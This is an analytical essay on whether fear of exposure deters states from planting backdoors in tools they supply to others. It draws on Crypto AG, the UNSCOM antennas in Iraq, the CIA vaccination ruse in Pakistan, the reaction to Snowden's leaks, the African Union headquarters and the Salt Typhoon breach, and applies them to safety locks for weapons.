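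After losing the Falklands War to Britain in 1982, Argentina became convinced that its Crypto AG machines were compromised. Widman flew to Buenos Aires and said that the NSA had probably broken an old voice scrambler, a type of device known to be insecure, but that the main cipher machines were "unbreakable". According to the CIA history, the Argentines "swallowed hard, but kept buying". Also in 1982, the American journalist James Bamford published a book on the NSA that described the agency's dealings with Hagelin. Crypto AG dismissed it as rumour, and Dover and Aldrich find that the book did not harm the operation.

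President Reagan caused the next scare in April 1986. After a bomb killed American soldiers in a West Berlin disco, he announced on television that Libya's embassy in East Berlin had received orders for the attack and had later reported its success to Tripoli. Listeners could infer that the United States was reading Libya's diplomatic messages. Iran knew that Libya used Crypto AG machines. Iranian officials questioned Hans Bühler, the company's leading salesman in Iran, at length, but they continued to buy from the company.

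In March 1992 Iran arrested Bühler and held him for nine months. According to the Daily Herald, Tehran was finally acting on its old suspicions. Crypto Museum's *Hans Bühler* notes that the Iranian charges never mentioned rigged machines, and that the CIA thought Iran had seized him as a bargaining chip for an Iranian in Swiss custody. The CIA's explanation fits better, because Iran resumed its purchases almost immediately.

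Bühler had known nothing about the backdoors, but after his release he began telling the press that the machines were rigged. Crypto AG fired him in March 1993, and a week later he contacted Frutiger. In March 1994 the two appeared on Swiss television, with Frutiger shown only in silhouette, and said that German and American intelligence had manipulated the machines. Bühler had even identified the BND as the owner. Michael Grupe, Wagner's successor, knew the accusations were true but denied them on the same programme. According to the CIA history, his performance may have saved the operation.

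Two Swiss federal police investigations failed to settle whether the machines were rigged. After Frutiger's dismissal in 1977, the police quietly examined some machines and found that the algorithms were not what they should be, but did not think this was enough for a court. In 1994 they questioned former engineers and board members. One engineer said he had proof of manipulation but could not produce it because he had signed a confidentiality agreement. The police closed the case that December. Some senior officers in Swiss military intelligence already knew about the foreign owners, and one had told the CIA that he could ensure any official investigation found nothing.

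In December 1995 the Baltimore Sun published the best evidence yet, minutes of a 1975 meeting that listed an NSA cryptographer among those discussing a new Crypto AG machine. The company called the story "pure invention". By then Bühler had accepted a legal settlement in which he declared his accusations groundless and agreed to pay 100,000 francs each time he spoke to the press.

Proof came decades after suspicion. At least four governments found flaws between 1976 and 1979, but the CIA's own account was not published until fifty years after the purchase of Crypto AG. That delay corresponds to a yearly chance of proof of about 2%, though a single case gives only a rough estimate. In the earlier model's table, fear of discovery deterred least at that rate.

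### Who left, who stayed and why

After the revelations of the mid-1990s, at least half a dozen countries cancelled or suspended their contracts, among them Argentina, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Indonesia. They were a small share of more than 120 customers, but Saudi Arabia, Italy and Indonesia had been among the company's four biggest in 1981. The fourth, Iran, stayed. Crypto AG had already stopped making a profit in 1987, and by the mid-1990s it would have closed without money from the US government.

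Exposure hurt Crypto AG, but its owner wanted intelligence and could afford the losses. When Huawei's spokesman called spying for Beijing "corporate suicide", he assumed that a company that spies for a state needs its sales to survive.

Customers may have stayed so long partly because they feared their neighbours more than the United States. Dover and Aldrich suggest that Argentina may have guessed that the Americans were listening but minded less than if Chile had been, and that Pakistan worried more about India than about the United States. This is an inference, though the Argentine navy's behaviour in 1979 supports it. It cannot explain why Argentina kept buying after the United States sided with Britain in the 1982 Falklands War.

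Limited money and expertise explain more of why governments kept buying. A government that gave up its machines had to replace them in every embassy and military headquarters, with no assurance that the new ones would be safer. Egypt eventually turned to an Austrian supplier, Mils Electronic, which the BND controlled. When Chile threatened to buy from an American company, Datotek, Widman replied that Datotek would never get an export licence, knowing that the NSA could make sure of it. Crypto Museum names only two manufacturers that Western agencies did not control, Gretag in Switzerland and RanData in Australia, and Crypto AG's owners ran smear campaigns against Gretag.

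Some customers could not have judged whether a replacement was secure. When Widman questioned the Egyptians about their suspicions, they criticised features that had nothing to do with security, and he concluded that they were guessing. Nigeria bought a large number of machines and left them in a warehouse in their original packaging. A new model was enough to reassure customers like these. Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring's *Operation Rubicon* finds that the replacements were no more secure than the originals but usually ended the complaints.

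Customers also seem to have trusted the machines because other governments used them. Andreas Linde, a Swedish businessman who bought the company's international business in 2018, had heard the allegations but dismissed them because so many governments were still customers. He assumed they had tested the machines thoroughly and would have left if they had found anything. If each government reasons this way, all of them may rely on an inspection that nobody has done properly.

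The operation also depended on a few unusually capable people. Before Widman arrived, the partners had put research under a man from Siemens who could not cope with the secrecy, failed to calm the customers or the staff, and began to drink. If Widman had been no better, the Argentine crisis of 1982 might have ended the operation. The CIA recruited Widman and later gave him a medal, so its praise of him deserves some skepticism, but the contrast with his predecessor suggests that another agency could not count on finding someone as capable.

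### When fear of exposure did make a difference

Fear of exposure had some effect even here. In 1957 Friedman proposed that the United States buy Crypto AG outright. The NSA strongly opposed the idea because its officials thought the purchase was not worth the risk and that they could probably break at least some of the new machines without it. The CIA negotiated a price of $2 million, but in October 1959 the NSA, evenly divided on the merits, withdrew its support. According to Dobson's *Operation Rubicon* (2020), NSA leaders still believed in the late 1960s that buying the company was unnecessary because most customers were too unsophisticated to protect their messages.

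The NSA changed its mind in 1969, when the Germans were ready to go ahead without it and there was a danger that electronic ciphers might become unbreakable. Its earlier refusal is evidence that risk can restrain an intelligence agency, but the restraint lasted only while the expected gain was small. Siemens also became afraid and in December 1969 backed out of an agreement to become a half-owner, though it still accepted 5% of the company's sales in return for its advice.

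The clearest comparison comes from 1993, when the two owners faced the same scandal over the same machines and made opposite choices.

| | BND | CIA |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Had used the profits to pay for other operations and now faced losses | Had never depended on the profits |
| Spying on allies | Objected to rigging machines for countries such as Italy and Spain | Wanted to sell rigged machines to almost everyone |
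| Bühler's bail of $1 million | Paid all of it | Agreed to pay half, but the White House refused |
| Decision | Sold its half for about $17 million | Bought that half and continued until 2018 |

The chance of further exposure was much the same for both, so they must have differed in what they expected to gain or lose. Historians disagree about the Germans' main motive. Dover and Aldrich write that fear of full public revelation triggered the decision to leave. Dobson gives more weight to strategy, arguing that a newly reunified Germany saw its future in a common Europe and could not comfortably go on reading Italian and Greek messages. In Dobson's account, money and fear of further revelations added to the pressure.

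These two explanations overlap. German leaders feared exposure largely because the victims included European partners whose trust they needed, so loyalty to Europe raised C, the harm from exposure. The United States had less to fear from those governments' anger. Money is a separate motive because financial trouble reduced what the BND gained by staying, but we cannot tell from the sale alone how much it mattered. In the early 1990s the BND also handed the Americans its control of TST Timmann, a small German maker of cipher devices. Crypto Museum attributes this to fear of exposure after Bühler's arrest and mentions no financial trouble at that company, which slightly supports fear as a motive for the Crypto AG sale too.

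The decision to leave also came from politicians rather than spies. In the German history, senior intelligence officers blame political leaders for ending one of the BND's most successful programmes. This supports the premise that deterrence works only if the people who would face the consequences of exposure make the decision. German politicians, who would have had to face angry counterparts in Rome and Madrid, chose to leave. In the US State Department, by contrast, only the Secretary of State was cleared to know how the operation worked, so the diplomats who would have had to repair the damage could not warn against it.

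None of this helped the customers. The BND did not close the backdoor or tell anyone about it, and after leaving the operation it kept breaking Crypto AG ciphers through a secret alliance with Denmark, France, the Netherlands and Sweden. The CIA responded to the worst security breach in the operation's history by buying full control of Crypto AG, which was losing money. It also secretly bought a second cipher manufacturer and supported a third.

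### What followed the revelation of 2020

The CIA sold Crypto AG's assets in 2018 for an estimated $50 million to $70 million, so it no longer had a company to lose when the story broke on 11 February 2020. The disclosure instead hurt Linde's new firm, Crypto International, although he said he had known nothing about the CIA. Switzerland suspended the firm's export licence, and police searched its offices. By July it was preparing to dismiss 83 of its 85 employees.

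The Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee, the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, opened an inquiry within days. Its report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), concluded that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since the autumn of 1993 that foreign agencies owned the company and that it exported weak machines. The service then began collecting customer lists and technical details so that it could break the ciphers itself. The federal police closed their investigation for lack of grounds in December 1994, more than a year after the service had learned the truth. TRT World's *Parliament says Switzerland benefitted from CIA-controlled encryption firm* (2020) reported that the service had not informed the Swiss government at the time.

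The report embarrassed Switzerland, whose neutrality had helped to sell the machines. The Swiss Parliament's *Fall Crypto AG* records that the Swiss government gave its formal reply in May 2021. In *The CIA rigged foreign spy devices for years*, Kornbluh (2020) called on the CIA and the NSA to release the decrypted messages, which might reveal what happened to people abducted by South American secret police in the 1970s. He also urged the CIA to publish its history of the operation, suggesting that this would let the US government take credit for the operation's achievements.

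## What exposure has cost, and who paid

Crypto AG sold encryption machines to governments that knew others wanted their secrets. A safety programme, by contrast, has an aim that both sides claim to share, so spying through it puts that aim at risk as well as the spy's reputation. US intelligence has spied through such programmes at least twice. In Iraq it hid listening equipment in the system that United Nations inspectors used to watch weapons sites, and in Pakistan it used a vaccination campaign in the hunt for Osama bin Laden.

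### Hidden antennas in the UN's monitoring system

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. UNSCOM began without a formal budget. It borrowed most of its staff, equipment and transport from member states, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a history by its successor, UNMOVIC.

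UNSCOM's video cameras at Iraqi sites that could be making weapons ran on batteries and recorded onto tape, so someone had to drive out regularly to change both. UNSCOM wanted live pictures in Baghdad, and the United States offered to build a chain of radio relays to carry them. Barton Gellman of the Washington Post told Frontline's *Spying on Saddam* (1999) that covert operatives installed the relays and built in a hidden antenna that could pick up microwave communications. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, dates the installation to 1996 and says the antennas intercepted messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. Nobody told UNSCOM, and the intelligence had nothing to do with its mandate.

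This is the closest known case to a backdoor in a shared safety tool, although the antennas listened to the host country rather than to the UN body that had accepted the equipment. In that respect it resembles the silo sensors that worried Simmons. The antennas did not degrade the pictures, so the safety loss s was close to zero while the antennas stayed secret, and only fear of discovery could have deterred the agencies.

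UNSCOM did consent to a second eavesdropping operation. In 1995 a senior Iraqi defector revealed that the security units guarding Saddam Hussein were also hiding his weapons, and the inspectors decided to listen to those units' radios. According to TIME, they first carried Israeli scanners around Iraq in backpacks. In March 1998 American agents travelling as UNSCOM staff replaced these with unmanned devices hidden in ordinary objects, which sent the intercepted radio traffic by satellite to NSA headquarters. Washington passed on the parts that concerned weapons and kept the rest. One official told the magazine that this material "helped us only moderately". Another asked whether they were "supposed to put our fingers in our ears" when they overheard something interesting.

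If those officials were right, the United States risked a disarmament programme for a modest gain, though they had a motive to understate that gain. The operation UNSCOM had consented to also shows how a channel can grow beyond what was agreed without anyone planting anything. UNSCOM had asked for help with listening, but the NSA controlled the recordings.

The Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported on the radio intercepts on 6 January 1999, and the Post described the antennas on 2 March. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman said that everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM, but would not discuss whether it had kept UNSCOM uninformed. Secretary-General Kofi Annan and both men who had led UNSCOM denied knowing about the antennas. Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM when the antennas were installed, called the operation "a fatal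 lack of judgment".

His successor, Richard Butler, was more guarded. In *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM* (Scoblic, 1999), he said that an extra circuit "might have been added" to American-supplied equipment, and that he could not know what others had done behind his back. He did know that staff from several other countries had reported privately to their governments, and he thought Russian complaints about American spying were partly "crocodile tears".

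Scott Ritter, an American inspector, told Frontline that he had noticed suspicious activity and reported it to UNSCOM's deputy chairman, Charles Duelfer, who was also American. By Ritter's account, Duelfer advised him to "stop digging" or face trouble with the FBI. Butler disputed other parts of Ritter's story, and Ritter is the only source for this conversation. If his account is accurate, someone on the recipient's side came close to finding the backdoor, and a colleague from the supplier's country warned him off. Neither UNSCOM nor Iraq had opened the equipment and found the antennas. The public learned of them about three years after they were installed, when American officials talked to a reporter.

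### How far the exposure ended the inspections

Iraq banned weapons inspections on 5 August 1998 and monitoring on 31 October, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. UN staff left Baghdad in December, just before American and British air strikes. The detailed press reports came afterwards, so they cannot have caused Iraq's break with the inspectors.

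Suspicion of the inspectors had caused some of the damage before the spying was exposed. Iraq had called them spies for years and expelled the Americans among them in late 1997. Trevor Findlay, a verification specialist, argues in Arms Control Today's *The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* that Iraq used the allegations as an excuse because it resented the intrusive inspections. David Kay, who led early nuclear inspections in Iraq, told Frontline that Iraq had undermined UNSCOM, but he also called the partnership with intelligence agencies "a bargain with the devil" because the agencies would sooner or later use the access for their own work. Butler blamed the Security Council, where Russia, China and France wanted the crisis over. All three men had worked for UNSCOM or sympathised with it, but the dates support their accounts.

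The exposure did more to keep UNSCOM from recovering. In February 1999 Butler, already facing criticism in the Council, announced that he would not seek another term, and that December the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Iraq kept inspectors out until November 2002. During those years it worked on forbidden missiles, which by UNMOVIC's account it had not done while the monitoring system was running. The antennas account for some of that lost safety, but probably less than half, since Iraq and three permanent members of the Council already wanted the old inspections to end.

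The UN designed UNMOVIC to be harder to use as cover. Its staff worked on UN contracts, whereas governments had lent and paid for almost all of UNSCOM's staff. It trained a reserve of inspectors from more than 50 countries, bought most of its own equipment, and bought commercial satellite pictures to rely less on American ones. Its chairman, Hans Blix, promised that intelligence would flow only from governments to the inspectors.

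These reforms had drawbacks. Governments had lent UNSCOM some of their best experts free of charge, especially in the early years, and UNMOVIC kept only about a third of the experienced staff. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, supported Blix's efforts to keep the inspectors independent but warned that refusing to share information with governments would weaken inspections. For instance, inspectors who found a suspicious machine had routinely asked the country that made it for more information.

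UNMOVIC's independence also had limits. It used encryption supplied by a member state because it needed to keep its plans from Iraq and thought that shutting out the world's best codebreakers mattered less. That was a sensible choice for inspectors, but it would not have reassured Iraq.

Iraq did not refuse UNMOVIC entry to any site during 731 inspections. An American army was gathering on its borders at the time, so we cannot tell how much the reforms contributed to this cooperation.

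### The vaccination ruse in Pakistan

In 2011 the CIA suspected that bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a vaccination campaign in the city, hoping to get DNA from the children in the compound. No public evidence shows that the plan produced a usable sample. American forces killed bin Laden that May, and The Guardian exposed the ruse in July.

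The Pakistani Taliban had campaigned against vaccines since the early 2000s, falsely claiming that polio drops were a plot to sterilise Muslim girls. Now they also had a true story to cite, and they issued religious edicts accusing health workers of spying for the United States.

*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) measured how vaccination changed after the disclosure. It used a large household survey to compare children born before the disclosure with children born after it. It then compared the change between districts, according to how well a coalition of Islamist parties had done there in the 2008 election. The reasoning was that parents in districts with more Islamist voters would be more likely to believe the Taliban. Economists call this design difference-in-differences. To take invented numbers, if vaccination fell by 2 percentage points where Islamists were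 weak and by 12 where they were strong, the design would attribute the extra 10 points to the disclosure and the propaganda that followed.

Vaccination rates fell by 23% to 39% in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support relative to districts at the 10th. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the economists report that the two groups of districts had not been diverging before July 2011, and that the number of vaccination drives and clinics did not change differently between them afterwards. This suggests that parents were refusing vaccines that were still available. Parents also became less likely to consult health workers when a child fell ill. The drop in vaccination was larger for girls, as one would expect if parents believed the sterilisation rumour.

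The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A working paper by Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann put the decline at 12% to 20% for each standard deviation of Islamist support, while the later summary put it at 9% to 13%. The design measures only differences between districts, so if the disclosure frightened parents everywhere equally, it would miss that part of the damage. It also cannot separate the effect of the ruse from the effect of the Taliban's use of it, although a supplier weighing exposure should count both, because hostile groups will exploit a scandal.

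The exposure contributed to the killing of health workers. In June 2012 a militant commander banned polio vaccination in North Waziristan, citing American drone strikes and Afridi's work for the CIA. That December gunmen killed at least nine polio workers in a few days, and the UN suspended its part of the campaign. Attackers have killed many more vaccinators and their guards since. Some of this violence would have happened anyway, because the Taliban were already hostile. Polio cases in Pakistan first fell, from 198 in 2011 to 58 in 2012, then rose to 306 in 2014, well after the disclosure, when the ban had left large numbers of children unprotected.

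Others suffered too. A Pakistani court sentenced Afridi to 33 years in prison, officially for helping a militant group. Pakistan ordered Save the Children's foreign staff to leave the country after investigators linked the charity to Afridi. The charity denied any part in the ruse. Leon Panetta, who directed the CIA during the operation, had become secretary of defence ten days before the Guardian published its story.

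In January 2013 the deans of twelve American schools of public health wrote to President Obama in protest. Lisa Monaco, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, replied in May 2014 that the CIA's director had ordered the agency in August 2013 to make no operational use of vaccination programmes or their workers, and not to exploit genetic material obtained through them. The order applies worldwide and is a real restriction, but it took two years and does not cover other kinds of aid. It is also an internal policy that a later director could withdraw without telling anyone.

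### What Snowden's leaks were expected to cost American business

People who say exposure is costly usually mean that it loses trade, and Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 were the largest test of that claim. They suggested that American technology companies had given the NSA access to customers' data, willingly or not, and that the agency had tampered with American equipment being shipped to foreign buyers.

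The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank close to the industry, predicted in August 2013 that American cloud companies would lose between $21.5 billion and $35 billion over three years. For the lower figure, it assumed that they would lose about a tenth of the foreign market to competitors, and for the higher one, a fifth. It based these assumptions on a survey of the cloud industry taken just after the first leaks, in which 10% of respondents outside the United States said they had cancelled a project with an American provider and 56% said they were less likely to use one. James Staten, an analyst at the research company Forrester, thought the estimate was too low. He included the business that American providers would lose if American customers also avoided the cloud, and the losses of providers in other countries whose governments also spied, and reached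 $180 billion, about a quarter of the industry's revenue.

Some American companies lost business. In late 2013 the network equipment maker Cisco reported that orders had fallen by 18% in China, 25% in Brazil and 30% in Russia. That December Brazil chose Swedish fighter jets over Boeing's for a contract worth $4.5 billion, and a Brazilian official told Reuters that the NSA had ruined the Americans' chances. In 2014 the German government dropped Verizon as a network provider. IBM said it would spend more than $1 billion on data centres abroad, partly to reassure foreign customers.

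None of these figures isolates the effect of the leaks. Cisco's orders also fell by 18% in Mexico and India, which suggests general weakness in emerging markets. The Swedish jet was cheaper than Boeing's, and Sweden offered to share more of its technology.

American cloud companies did not lose customers on the scale predicted. Amazon's cloud revenue rose from about $3 billion in 2013 to $12 billion in 2016, the period covered by the forecasts. In Europe, where anger was greatest, local providers' share of the cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% by 2022, according to Synergy Research Group. Forrester reported in 2015 that spying would cost American suppliers less than it had expected. The think tank said that year that the loss would probably far exceed $35 billion, but it offered no new measurement of the total.

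Growth on this scale does not prove that the loss was zero, because Amazon might have grown even faster without the leaks. But if foreigners had taken their business elsewhere, as forecast, the share held by providers elsewhere should have risen, and it fell.

The forecasts were wrong mainly because they relied on what customers said they would do. Moving a company's data is more expensive than answering a survey, and the American services were often the best available. The Pew Research Center found a similar gap in public opinion. Between 2013 and 2014, the share of Germans who thought the US government respected its people's personal freedoms fell from 81% to 58%, but the share with a favourable view of the United States fell only from 53% to 51%.

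To keep their customers, the companies also encrypted the links between their data centres, stored European data in Europe and fought the government in court. Part of the cost of exposure therefore appears as higher spending by the companies rather than as lost sales. Exposure also harmed intelligence work. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said in 2016 that the leaks had brought forward the spread of commercial encryption by seven years.

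In the model, C was therefore well above zero but much smaller than the most vocal forecasters claimed. The forecasters were not neutral, since the think tank wanted Congress to restrain surveillance and a large estimate helped its case.

### The African Union's headquarters

China paid $200 million for the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which a Chinese state company built. The building opened in January 2012. In January 2018 Le Monde reported that its computers had sent data to servers in Shanghai every night for five years. Technicians had noticed in January 2017 that network traffic peaked between midnight and two in the morning, when the offices were almost empty. The African Union replaced its servers, turned down a Chinese offer to configure the new ones, and had specialists search the building. They reportedly found microphones in desks and walls.

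The Chinese ambassador called the report absurd. Moussa Faki Mahamat, who chaired the African Union's executive commission, said the allegations were false, and Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, said he was not worried about spying in the building. Nobody has published technical evidence that outsiders could check, so the allegations rest on what unnamed officials told journalists. The African Union had also kept silent for a year after the reported discovery, as the Argentine navy did when it found the flaw in its Crypto AG machines.

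The African Union's relations with China continued much as before. In May 2019 the union signed an agreement to work on broadband, cloud computing and artificial intelligence with Huawei, which had already supplied much of the equipment in the union's headquarters. In December 2020 Reuters reported that suspected Chinese hackers had been copying footage from the headquarters' security cameras, which China denied. That same month a Chinese company began building a new headquarters nearby for Africa's public health agency, again as a gift from China.

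Exposure seems to have done China little harm here. African leaders may not have believed the report, or may have been able to say they didn't because no proof was public. But the African Union replaced its servers and rejected Chinese help, which suggests that its own technicians took the threat seriously. Money explains more, since Western governments were not offering a free headquarters. Changing suppliers might also only have changed who was listening, as Le Monde had earlier reported that British intelligence intercepted African Union officials' emails.

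American companies after Snowden and China after Le Monde's report both kept most of their customers, although the accusations against the companies came with thousands of leaked documents and those against China with almost none. In both cases, customers had no attractive alternative. A state that can't build its own safety tools is in the same position. It may stay with a supplier it distrusts, and a supplier that knows this has less to fear from discovery.

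### Why an agency may go ahead when its country loses

Even severe consequences of exposure will not deter people who expect others to suffer them. In the cases above, the agencies received the intelligence, while most of the harm fell on UN inspectors, Pakistani children, vaccinators, and companies that sell computers.

The earlier model, with invented numbers, can show the size of the problem. In this version, the country still loses $250 million a year in safety and $200 million in expected exposure cost, but the backdoor brings in only $100 million a year in intelligence. The agency feels a tenth of each cost, through lost access, damaged careers and angry calls from other departments.

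| Millions of dollars a year | The whole country | The agency |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence gained (b) | 100 | 100 |
| Safety lost (s) | 250 | 25 |
| Expected cost of exposure (hC) | 200 | 20 |
| Net result | −350 | +55 |

A government that weighed all the consequences would leave the tool alone, but its intelligence agency would insert the backdoor. The table also weakens the best argument for trusting safety tools, which is that the supplier wants them to work. The country does want that, but the agency's success depends on what it learns, and its officers aren't promoted for preventing accidents in other countries.

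The division between agency and country would matter less if the departments that stand to lose had a say, but secrecy tends to keep them out. Each extra person who knows about an operation makes a leak more likely, so an agency has a legitimate reason to tell as few people as possible. Diplomats and trade officials are easy to leave out, as happened with Crypto AG. In October 2013 the Wall Street Journal reported that the NSA had monitored the phones of some 35 world leaders, including the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, and that President Obama had learned of this only that summer, nearly five years into his presidency. If the report is right, he could not have weighed the risk of exposure before then, even though he would be the one who had to apologise.

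Agencies do suffer some of the damage. The faster spread of encryption that Clapper described hurt the NSA, and an agency also loses sources and methods whenever an operation becomes public. A cautious director might therefore feel more than a tenth of the damage. But the leaks did little harm to officials' careers. Clapper stayed in his post for more than three years afterward, until the end of Obama's presidency.

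### The process for disclosing software flaws

The United States has one procedure in which those who stand to lose take part. When an agency learns of a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about, it can tell the maker, who will fix it, or keep quiet and use the flaw for spying. The government decides which to do through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which dates from about 2010. The White House published the current rules in November 2017.

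An agency that finds such a flaw submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, which notifies the other members. A board then discusses whether to disclose it. The board includes the CIA and the Defense Department, as well as the departments of State, Commerce, Treasury, Energy and Homeland Security. Under the rules, members must consider how widely the product is used, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful it is for intelligence. They must also consider how relations with industry and other countries would change if people learned that the government had kept the flaw secret. The deterrence argument expects a supplier to make almost the same calculation, and here the departments responsible for trade and diplomacy, Commerce and State, take part in it.

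The process seems to produce some disclosures. An official report said the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but did not say how many it kept.

The published rules apply to newly discovered flaws. They do not mention flaws that an agency designs and plants, which are not discoveries in any ordinary sense. They also exempt flaws that agreements with foreign or private partners bar the government from disclosing, and an agency that plants a backdoor with a manufacturer's help would probably have such an agreement. A secret rule may cover planted flaws, but a recipient has no reason to rely on one.

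The omission matters because the 2013 surveillance review group on which Peter Swire served had recommended that the government not weaken generally available commercial software in any way. The disclosure process broadly follows the group's separate recommendation about flaws that agencies find, but no public rule adopts the one against weakening software. Even if one did, it would not cover a safety lock made specially for a rival's missiles, because that is not generally available commercial software.

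### When exposure changed what governments did

Defenders of the deterrence argument can reply that governments changed course after several of these scandals. The CIA stopped using vaccination programmes as cover, NIST withdrew the NSA's suspect random-number generator, and reunified Germany pulled out of Crypto AG when it risked exposure. In January 2014 President Obama said the United States would not monitor the leaders of close allies without a compelling security reason. His directive that day required officials to weigh the risks of intelligence gathering to foreign relations and trade, including the loss of trust in American companies. In 2015 Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records.

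This is good evidence that exposure does enough harm for leaders to notice. It is weaker evidence that the prospect of exposure restrains an agency beforehand, since all but the German decision came after the damage. The new rules also tend to forbid only the method that caused the embarrassment, so an officer who may no longer use vaccinators can still consider water engineers.

The most lasting pressure came from a court. In 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained that Facebook could not protect his data from the NSA if it sent them to the United States. In 2015 the European Union's highest court struck down the main agreement for transferring personal data across the Atlantic, and in 2020 it did the same to the replacement. Thousands of American companies relied on those agreements. In October 2022 President Biden ordered new limits on electronic surveillance and set up a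 body to which Europeans can take complaints. Most of the companies' customers had stayed, but the court could burden all the companies at once without any customer switching suppliers.

Biden's order came nine years after Snowden's leaks, even with thousands of leaked documents, a determined plaintiff and a court that both the United States and Europe had to take seriously.

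## Whether the record of spying carries over to safety tools for weapons

The cases so far involve cipher machines, a random-number standard, a monitoring system for weapons sites and a vaccination campaign. None involves one state giving another a lock or monitor for the recipient's own weapons.

### What the record leaves out

The record includes only backdoors that have been found, so it omits the suppliers' successes and makes discovery look more likely than it is. Suppose that states planted some backdoors ten years ago and that h, the yearly chance of discovery, is 2%. Only 18% of them would have been found by now. If we knew of five, there would be about 27 in all, with 22 still hidden.

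Most decisions not to tamper are also missing from the record, which makes states look more willing to tamper than they are. If states planted those 27 backdoors and turned down 27 other chances, they tampered half the time, but if they turned down 270, they tampered about one time in eleven. The five known cases would look the same either way, so we cannot use a list of scandals to estimate how often fear of discovery deters states.

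The record of how much exposure harms a state has a related bias. Officials tend to approve an operation when they expect exposure to be bearable, so the record probably leaves out the operations whose exposure would have done the most harm. The fairly mild losses of Crypto AG's owners may therefore understate what a state would lose if it were caught rigging a rival's nuclear locks. The bias is smaller if officials ignored the possible harm or misjudged it, as some of them seem to have done.

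There seems to be no public record of a state that considered tampering with a safety device and decided against it. When the Americans told Moscow about PALs, they shared only a description, so they had nothing to tamper with. The nearest examples concern ciphers. In 1959 the NSA refused to support buying Crypto AG, and in 1993 Germany left the operation. We know about both only because the operation went ahead anyway and somebody leaked its history. An agency that rejected a proposal for good would leave a memo that nobody has much reason to leak. Its government would hardly want to publish the memo either, since the recipient would learn that someone had proposed the backdoor. We should therefore expect to see very few refusals even if they are common.

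Sabotage held in reserve is harder to learn about than eavesdropping, which goes on every day and gives people many chances to notice it. In *Timing of cyber conflict*, Axelrod and Iliev (2014) warned against judging one's vulnerability by what happens when little is at stake, because an attacker may be waiting for something bigger. Events in Lebanon later supported this warning. According to The Washington Post (2024), Israel had been slipping booby-trapped walkie-talkies to Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed Lebanese militia, since 2015, yet a list of known backdoors drawn up in August 2024 would have left them out.

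### The supplier's own stake in the tool

Unlike the supplier of a cipher machine, the supplier of a safety tool suffers if it fails, because an accident in the rival's arsenal could start a war. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) makes this argument for AI, suggesting that the United States may want to make its competitors safer in its own interest, as it did with PALs.

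Even a backdoor that leaves the tool's protection intact puts the supplier's safety at risk, because a recipient that finds it will probably remove the whole tool. In the earlier example, which used invented numbers, the tool was worth $5 billion a year to the supplier. If the rival went without a replacement for ten years, the supplier would lose safety worth $50 billion on top of the $10 billion exposure cost. With h at 2%, the expected loss from discovery rises from $200 million a year to $1.2 billion. A backdoor that only copies information would have to yield very valuable information to justify that loss.

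The American antennas in Iraq are the best evidence against relying on this restraint. The United States wanted the UN to find Iraq's weapons, but its agencies still hid equipment in the monitoring system that helped the UN do so. Washington may have cared less about a gap in those inspections than it would about an accidental nuclear launch. But if an agency feels only a tenth of the damage, as in the earlier illustration, it would count the $1.2 billion as $120 million.

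The shared interest in safety also gives the supplier a reason not to weaken a lock, but little reason not to add a kill switch. Both states want to keep the recipient's weapons from firing by accident. They disagree about whether the weapons should fire when the recipient's government orders it, since the supplier would be the target. A lock that sometimes refuses a valid code is therefore a defect to the recipient but an advantage to the supplier.

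If the recipient came to suspect a hidden kill switch, the switch could still make the supplier less safe by increasing the dangers the lock was supposed to reduce. A government that doubts its missiles will fire may remove the locks or let local commanders launch without a code. It may also fire early in a crisis, before the supplier can disable the missiles.

### When someone else finds the entrance

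If a supplier leaves itself a way in, other people may use it. The stolen backdoor at Juniper is one example, and the breach of American telephone companies revealed in 2024 is a much larger one.

Since 1994 the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) has required American phone companies to build their networks so that police can listen in with a court's permission. In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Salt Typhoon, a group of hackers working for the Chinese state, had broken into AT&T, Verizon and Lumen. Nextgov's *It's time to rethink how wiretaps work after Chinese hack, experts say* (2024) reports that the hackers may have spent months inside the systems that handle these wiretaps. The number of companies found to have been hacked later rose to at least nine.

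In November, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, confirmed that the hackers had copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. A foreign intelligence service could use such records to learn which of its people the FBI was watching. The hackers also took customers' call records and intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics.

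Bruce Schneier, in *China Possibly Hacking US "Lawful Access" Backdoor*, pointed out that experts had opposed this kind of mandated access for years. The breach supports them, but it is weaker evidence about hidden backdoors, because CALEA is a public law and the public could know that the wiretap systems existed and roughly what they did. It is also unclear whether the hackers got in through those systems. According to Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with 'much broader' aims, officials say* (2024), a senior FBI official said that the hackers had reached the wiretap systems but had much broader aims. The case does show that an intruder already inside a network may exploit access meant for somebody else.

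In a weapon, the consequences could be far worse. If a third state took control of a kill switch in a rival's missile locks and disabled the missiles, the rival would naturally blame the supplier of the locks. If a war that started this way would cost the supplier $5 trillion, even a one in 10,000 chance of it each year has an expected cost of $500 million a year. That is more than twice the $200 million that fear of exposure contributed in the earlier example, and the supplier bears this risk even if nobody traces the backdoor to it.

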